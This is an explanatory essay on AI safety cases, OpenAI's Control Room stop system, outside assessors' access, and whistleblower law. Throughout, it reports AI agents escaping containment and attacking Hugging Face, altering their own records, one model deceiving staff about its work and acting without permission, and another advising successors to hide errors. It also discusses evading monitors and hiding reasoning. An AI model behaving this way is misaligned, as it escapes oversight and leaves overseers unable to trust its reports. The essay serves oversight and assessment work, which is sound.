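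In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that connects research jobs to a central control. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). When a job needs output from a model, the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If staff or a monitor have ordered the job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. OpenAI had applied this last rule to frontier research and planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

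Control Room makes a rule about safety cases harder to ignore, because a job cannot continue after someone revokes its authorisation. But software can confirm only that a safety case has been approved, not that it is sound. BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod was approved despite serious flaws. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often staff have used it.

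The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. These limits allow an hour and 35 seconds in total. OpenAI is working to remove the 35 seconds, which would shorten the total by about 1 percent. A safety case would have to show that stopping a job within an hour is soon enough. An hour probably would have been soon enough in July, when the attack went on for days, but a more capable model might need less time to carry out an attack.

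### Three stages from training to release

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages risk beyond training. A model passes through three stages, *research*, *internal deployment* and *external deployment*, and needs a safety review to move from one to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access. It relies heavily on containment and monitoring because it knows least about the model's behaviour at this point. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and can let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Containment can offer less protection there, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

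Each stage needs its own argument, because evidence from one may not apply to the next. A model that behaves well in a sealed sandbox has had no chance to misuse staff messages. Before internal deployment, reviewers therefore need to check what else the model will be able to access, as well as how it scored in training.

The three stages order the safety cases for a single model, but a developer usually has models at all three stages at once. Larkmoor might be selling its current coding agent while its engineers use a successor and train a third model. OpenAI asks at each stage whether the protections suit the model's abilities and access, so another document would have to cover the total risk from all three models.

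The post is also vaguer than the September guidelines about who decides. Under the guidelines, three named roles carry a veto over a training run, whereas in the post OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. An assessor would want to know which decisions the advisory group did not review, and who decided not to consult it.

### Whether the company's reliability has an argument behind it

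OpenAI's guidelines describe what a reliable developer would do. An organisation-level case would also need evidence that OpenAI follows them, such as a run that a leader vetoed or a dissent that changed a plan. The guidelines could produce such evidence, since dissents leave a written record and auditors can examine the safety case. But OpenAI published them while still putting them into practice, so in September its reliability was mostly an assumption.

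OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence. The decision became public at about the same time as the guidelines. thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

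The decision shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that they would stop one the company badly wanted, because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. The 11-day halt in September is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices, since it stopped work on its most capable models, although it did so only after one had escaped. A veto of a training run before any escape, over the objections of the team that wanted it, would be stronger evidence still.

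thezvi welcomes the guidelines and thinks that fully carrying them out would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is now. But he doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He objects to the habit of listing ways things could go wrong and dealing with each, because the list may be incomplete. The bakery's owner made the same mistake when she left out flour dust. OpenAI could reply that it never claimed to have a complete case, and that strong containment covers some dangers nobody has listed. That reply gets weaker as models get better at escaping.

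He also wants OpenAI to count an escape attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up, which would be an easy improvement. Even a failed attempt is evidence against the claim about the model's alignment. If only successful escapes reopen a safety case, the team may keep relying on alignment training that has already failed.

Outsiders can test some of these claims. According to thezvi's account of the agreements, four outside groups began assessing OpenAI's training and internal use in November, and OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases.

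### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models. He alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

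In a nested case, Bonta's allegations would challenge the organisation-level claim. If he is right, better sandboxes for a few models would not fix the cause. His allegation about the testing environment is easier to check than the one about culture, because records could show who knew about the environment's weaknesses and when.

Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If most of the incidents had a common cause, such as weak supervision of tests, they would be stronger evidence for Bonta's view of the organisation than 80 unrelated faults.

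The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the other remedies matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size. Other developers may respond by recording fewer incidents. A court could limit that risk by counting honest records in a company's favour.

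OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His reply is relevant to whether OpenAI is improving, but it does not address the allegation about what the company knew before July. No court had ruled on that allegation when the state filed its case.

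### Thresholds shared by several companies

Pusateri's point about other labs leads to a level above the organisation. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can surpass people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would ask mainly about *monitorability*, or how reliably people and software can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

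Their reason is competition. OpenAI says its September pause had a real cost, and that it did not know whether other labs were following comparable standards. A common threshold would let a careful company wait without falling behind, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. It could also give assessors a common test for whether an argument is good enough. OpenAI wrote in September that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

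OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and partly by other evaluations. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

A developer can measure perplexity early and track it over time. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also measures how well one model predicts text, so it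 stays the same whether a company runs one copy or lets hundreds work together, as they did in July. The "other evaluations" would have to cover that difference.

Shared standards would lead companies to rely on the same assumptions. If every developer passed the first threshold by showing that monitors can follow its models' written reasoning, a discovery that models can hide their reasoning would undermine every company's case at once. Somebody would then have to warn every developer and ensure the affected training stopped. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, which could pass on the warning. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.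 Those details include whether anybody outside a company could order it to stop a training run.

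## Outside assessors and the level at which they check, 2023 to 2026

An outside assessor who can't stop a training run can still find out whether what the developer says about it is true. People call many kinds of outside check "auditing", but at Larkmoor an assessor might do any of four different jobs:

- *Testing a system:* trying to get the coding agent to escape from its sandbox.
- *Reviewing an argument:* reading the coding agent's safety case and looking for steps that do not follow.
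- *Auditing compliance:* checking the logs to see whether staff read every serious alert within an hour, as Larkmoor's policy promises.
- *Judging the organisation:* finding out whether managers hear about bad results and would pause a product because of one.

A good result in one assessment job is weak evidence about the others. The coding agent might fail every attempt to escape, but its safety case might still overlook the bugs it leaves in hospital software. Staff might read every alert within an hour even if that is too slow. A company's case should therefore record both who the assessor was and which job they did.

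### Layers of audit and levels of assurance

In 2023, Jakob Mökander and co-authors proposed three layers of audit for large language models. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including its lines of responsibility. A model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. The results of each audit inform the others, so a product's auditors know what limits the model's auditors found.

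The three layers match the levels of a nested case fairly well. They determine what an auditor looks at, but not which job the auditor does there. A governance audit of Larkmoor could mean checking that it has a monitoring policy, or finding out whether anybody follows it on a busy night.

Assessors mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. This definition suits a safety case because it ties each assessor's work to a claim, but the claims concern the model and its safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, finds that assessors have typically queried a version of the model from outside the company, without seeing the systems in which the company's staff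 use it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) what tests of a finished model miss. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught the problem.

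*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and consider the company as a whole. The highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and co-authors recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, because nobody yet knows how to carry out the upper two.

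Larkmoor could attach such a level to each claim an outsider has checked. The claim "An assessor found no gap in our monitoring" is much weaker if the assessor saw only the records Larkmoor selected.

### What METR and Redwood Research did inside two companies

METR has done two of the four jobs, reviewing arguments and testing systems, and has helped to investigate an incident. It reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step. It was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument by reading a report closely, but can't establish that way whether the monitoring works as described.

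METR also tests models. It assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research but did not assess the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In this kind of assessment, outsiders get access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get harmful activity past some of the monitors that watch its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's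 infrastructure.

This was a system test, but the system belongs to the organisation. Because several models share the monitors, three weeks spent testing the monitors may improve a company's case more than three weeks spent testing one product. METR did not report testing what happens after an alert, such as whether a person reviews it in time. Larkmoor would need both the monitors and the response to alerts checked before its monitoring claim could support three products.

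METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team was two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 400 eight-hour days to read the board. The team had at most 18 person-days on site, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident. The investigators acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

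The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, they found agents using techniques that made the record differ from what the agents had done. On-site access helped the investigators ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and obtain a fuller set of transcripts.

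| Work | Job | Time and staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Reviewing an argument | No comparable visit | Reviewers depend on the developer's account of its systems |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Testing the company's monitors | One person for three weeks | Only some monitors, with no reported test of the response to alerts |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Investigating an incident | Three people, up to six days on site | No access to the model, incomplete records and unreliable AI analysis |

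In the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could identify failures of monitoring and containment that would be relevant to an organisation-level case. But they were there to explain one event. To judge whether the company was more likely to learn from the incident or repeat it, an assessor would have to come back and see what had changed.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four agreements concern its models' alignment or safeguards, but they involve different work.

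METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample partly trained versions of the model and records from training, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

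Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This addresses a weakness of many safety cases, in which the author both designs the test and reports the result. Transluce's access includes documents from OpenAI's safety cases, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

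Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and the description supports him. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but someone who helps to fix a system should not also be the one to independently verify that it works. Offshore verifiers in Britain, for example, are not allowed to examine equipment they have been responsible for.

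### Apollo's four claims

The fourth agreement is the clearest example of an assessor assigned to examine claims that could be used in a safety case. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

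A recent example of the kind of behaviour that concerns them comes from OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Claim Apollo will assess | Where it fits in a nested case | What could undermine a good result |
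|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training run | Apollo saw only part of the training |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Model | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Organisation | The monitors missed it |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Model for its reasoning, organisation for the monitors | The model can hide its reasoning |

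These claims depend on one another. Suppose a model at Larkmoor has attempted subversion three times. If the monitors have a 50 percent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that they miss all three is 0.5³, or about 13 percent, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that nothing had happened. If they have only a 5 percent chance, they will miss all three 86 percent of the time, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. Apollo therefore has to establish how reliable detection is before it can rely much on the records of internal use.

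The agreement divides the work into two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected models and partly trained versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and computing power, as well as conversations with researchers. Apollo can submit queries to the partly trained versions and see how they were rewarded during training. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but not simply because the material is unfavourable.

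Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This rule is sensible for a safety case because the author can record "Apollo reached this conclusion, but we withheld the main evidence" as a remaining doubt.

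Stricter rules apply to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. These rules protect OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding. They also give OpenAI some control over the evidence most needed for an organisation-level claim, since an engineer's account of how managers reacted to a warning may have no document supporting it.

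OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Who chooses the interviewees could make a large difference. Suppose 5 of Larkmoor's 100 engineers know about a serious flaw in monitoring and would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews 10 engineers at random has about a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five, or 84 percent with 30 interviews. If Larkmoor chooses the 10, the chance could be zero. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a manager asked to recommend helpful colleagues may think of the people who designed the system and are proud of it.

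By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what their agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo's work could support at most part of the training claim for one model, and none of the other three claims. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

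Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work has been useful. Without it, OpenAI could have cited a four-month assessment by six specialists, and outsiders would have had little reason to ask how much of the company the specialists had seen.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

On 12 September, Sam Altman had pledged to give independent assessors "employee-like access", matching a commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The November agreements give much less access than he pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-like access.

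Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the agreements, saying they gave deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. This defence is fair for some of the work, since Transluce can probably judge how good a deception test is without reading staff messages. But an assessor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs messages and unplanned conversations much more than access to a model.

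thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In other words, OpenAI has hired people to test systems and examine tests, but nobody to audit compliance or judge the organisation. That leaves the upper part of a nested case much as it was before they arrived.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards may explain why each group has different terms, but not why those terms fall short of the pledge, since there were no standards when Altman made it either. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge an overpromise that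 the company wanted to walk back quietly. He was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, so he may have a grievance, but he knew the earlier arrangements first-hand.

Anthropic chose a larger and more commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded assessor, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says assessors will have access comparable to an employee's and can observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Amodei has committed to a continuing arrangement, whereas OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

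Apollo's terms are narrower than Accenture's, but Apollo seems to have less to lose by criticising its host. For an organisation-level claim, Larkmoor would want both Accenture's promised access and Apollo's freedom to explain publicly what it could not check.

### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September, before OpenAI announced its pilots. They set out seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before the work begins. The table gives their recommendation for each question.

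| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | Continuously; until that is feasible, repeated reviews of flexible length |
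| When does it happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rules on redaction |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

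There is a strong case for continuous assessment because companies often change their monitoring. METR's March findings at Anthropic may already be out of date. If Larkmoor's monitoring claim relies on an assessor's visit in March and the company replaces the monitors in June, the contract between the modules of its safety case should treat the finding as expired.

The recommendation on access moves the burden of justification from the assessor to the developer. Assessors would get whatever they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. Larkmoor could refuse to show an assessor an unreleased design, for example, but it could not draw up a list of ten friendly engineers and leave the assessor to argue for an eleventh.

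Assessors would also keep editorial control of their reports and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. An organisation-level case could use those replies as evidence. An unfixed gap that assessors have reported in three different quarters is a defeater for any claim that the company responds to warnings.

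Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest reassuring developers with exit clauses, some of which could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. A company would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad, so readers would mainly see the good ones. A published assessment would then be poor evidence unless the assessor could at least announce that the company had withdrawn.

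They also list unannounced assessments as an option. These would be especially useful for judging an organisation, because staff can prepare for a scheduled visit. An assessor at Larkmoor could arrive on a Sunday night, set off a harmless alert and see whether anybody reads it within the hour.

### Independence, money and people

Mother Jones argues that the OpenAI assessments are not independent, because in many cases the company approves each member of the research team and can choose whom they interview. Choosing the interviewees is harder to defend than approving the team, because it affects what the assessors can learn. An AI company has reason to vet anyone who will see its training methods. States, similarly, must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets, and few people conclude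 from this that the inspections are worthless.

Companies can protect their secrets in other ways. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not alter them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. OpenAI's agreements also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong enough rules, an assessor could be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be free to join one directly.

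It is harder to settle who should pay the assessors. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition at Anthropic. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, but an audit firm that approves false accounts can face regulatory action and a lawsuit. AI assessors who are too generous do not seem to face a comparable penalty.

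Working unpaid does not make an assessor fully independent either. METR still needs developers to give it access, and an assessor who embarrasses one company may be refused access by others. It might be better for all developers to pay into a fund run by a body that assigns assessors to them. Companies could then no longer reward a friendly assessor with money or access. They would also have to trust that body with their secrets, which may be why they prefer to make their own agreements.

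The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's offices stop testing models or doing research elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time with standard contracts, shared methods and a dedicated contact at each company. They also expect demand to attract more assessors eventually. That is plausible, but the increase will take longer than the few months in which a developer may replace its best model.

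Until then, the same few groups will work at several developers. METR had worked inside OpenAI and was investigating Anthropic's incidents by October. This lets it compare companies, but it also means that several companies' cases rely on METR's methods. If its staff overlook a problem in multi-agent systems, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI could both be wrongly reassured for the same reason. Having different assessors examine the most important claims would reduce that risk, but only if they did the work properly, unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, which approved a safety case it had not read.

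Developers also object that a court may later obtain what an assessor writes down, as happened when a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, careful companies that invite assessors in may create evidence against themselves, a risk that careless companies can avoid by refusing. Confidentiality agreements offer only limited protection. This is a good reason to require every frontier developer to accept assessment, so that refusing brings no advantage.

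### What laws and agreements require

Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks, but of different things.

| Rule | Outside check | Level | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified, independent evaluators test models | Model | A commitment by companies that sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party audits compliance every year | Organisation's compliance | Law |
| California SB 53 | The developer discloses how far outsiders took part in assessing a model's risks | Model | Law |
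| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Outsiders assess safety controls | Organisation's controls | Voluntary |

The EU Code concentrates on testing. Because assessors are scarce, it lets a company proceed without a qualified evaluator if the company searched early and found none. The exception is understandable, but a Model Report that relies on it has no independent evidence for claims that may be hard to check later.

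The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Each year they must also hire an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with these requirements. This is the strongest of the four rules on who must do the checking. But an auditor could find that Larkmoor complied with the law without asking whether the promises in its framework are enough to prevent harm.

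OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi thinks this may be true, which illustrates how little the accord demands compared with Altman's pledge. A company can apparently meet the accord with several narrow assessments whose terms it negotiates separately.

None of the four rules requires an outsider to decide whether a developer's safeguards are enough for all its models together, or whether its managers would act on bad news. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would come closer to addressing the question about managers, because Transluce would receive information on how alignment test results affect decisions to release a model.

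## Internal reporting and whistleblowing as part of the case, 2024 to 2026

All three of Larkmoor's products depend on the claim that a person reads every serious alert within an hour. Suppose that on busy nights the monitoring team marks alerts as read in batches of 50 without opening them. An assessor who checks the logs finds nothing wrong, but five people on the night shift know about the practice.

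If an employee tells the author of the coding agent's safety case about a problem, the author has a defeater and must either get the problem fixed or withdraw the claim. A reporting channel is useful for this even when everybody means well. But the author works to the same launch date as the rest of the company, and a manager may ask her to wait until after the launch. A channel that bypasses such managers brings the concern to somebody responsible for the whole company, who can see that it also undermines the cases for the chat assistant and the research assistant.

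The channel's records are also evidence about the organisation. If staff raised 12 concerns last year, a reviewer can look up who answered each one, how long it took and what changed. An empty record is harder to interpret, because staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to report it.

### What silence is worth

A reviewer can estimate how much reassurance to take from an empty record. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that monitoring has a hidden problem and that, if it does, five people know. Each would report it with probability 0.3. The chance that all five keep quiet about a real problem is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. If nobody has reported anything, the chance that there is a problem anyway is:

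0.1 × 0.168 / (0.1 × 0.168 + 0.9) = 1.8 percent

Now suppose the five have seen a colleague lose her job after speaking up, and each would report with probability 0.02. The chance that they all keep quiet rises to 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, and the same formula gives 9.1 percent, only slightly below the reviewer's starting estimate of 10 percent.

Both results assume that the five decide independently and that nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. The first assumption is doubtful for people who share a shift and a manager. Suppose the reviewer thinks the team is equally likely to be open (0.3) or frightened (0.02). If she used the average reporting probability, 0.16, silence would leave a 4.4 percent chance of a problem. But fear would affect all five at once, so she should instead work out the chance that all five stay silent in each climate and average those two figures, which leaves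 a 5.6 percent chance. Every case that treats the absence of complaints as evidence that there is no problem therefore shares the assumption that the climate is open.

The second assumption is also unrealistic, because people make mistakes. Suppose that when nothing is wrong, each person in an open company has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and that fear reduces false alarms by the same proportion as true reports. The table shows the expected results for 100 claims like the one about monitoring, each with its own five people in a position to know.

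| | Open staff | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a real problem | 10 | 10 |
| Real problems that somebody reports | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Real problems that nobody reports | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claims with a false alarm | 20.4 | 1.5 |

In the open company, about seven in ten alarms are false. The frightened company misses nine out of ten problems, though it has far fewer alarms to deal with and a larger share of them are right. Investigating 29 alarms to find eight real problems seems well worth it when any one of the eight could disable a safeguard for three products.

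It would be hard to tell whether 0.3 is realistic. Larkmoor could ask its staff what they would do, but people may be braver in a survey than at work. A better method is to look at past problems that have come to light, and count how many people knew about each and how many of them reported it. If 20 people knew and one reported, the estimate is 0.05, and the chance of a problem when nobody reports one is 7.9 percent. Larkmoor should include problems it discovered through a report, or the estimate will be too low.

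### The 2024 proposals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That March, an inquiry had cleared the way for Sam Altman to return to OpenAI's board. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry gave employees no confidential way to share relevant information with investigators.

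In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

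That October, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball, whose views on AI regulation differed from his, proposed in Time magazine that developers publish their safety cases, among other information, and that employees who report problems have legal protection.

Publishing the case and protecting staff who report problems work better together. A published case gives staff a specific statement to dispute. If Larkmoor publishes the claim that a person reads every serious alert within an hour, a night-shift worker knows that the claim is false, whereas she could offer only a different opinion if Larkmoor said just that it takes monitoring seriously. Protecting staff also makes the published case more credible, because outsiders know that people who could contradict it are free to do so.

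### What California's law protects

SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report, inside the company, a breach of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

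The law therefore requires a way to report concerns without going through managers, and a record that a reviewer could ask to see. Outsiders will learn much less, because reports that reach the state are exempt from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised annual totals.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation. If an employee can show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order against the company must consider how the dismissal might deter other employees from speaking up. This is sensible because one dismissal can reduce everybody's willingness to report, as it did in the calculation.

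LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds the protection only partly successful. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is still unclear whether that covers only a few members of the safety team or anyone who works on information security. The risk they report must also exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and come from a model that helps with certain weapons, escapes control, or commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large.

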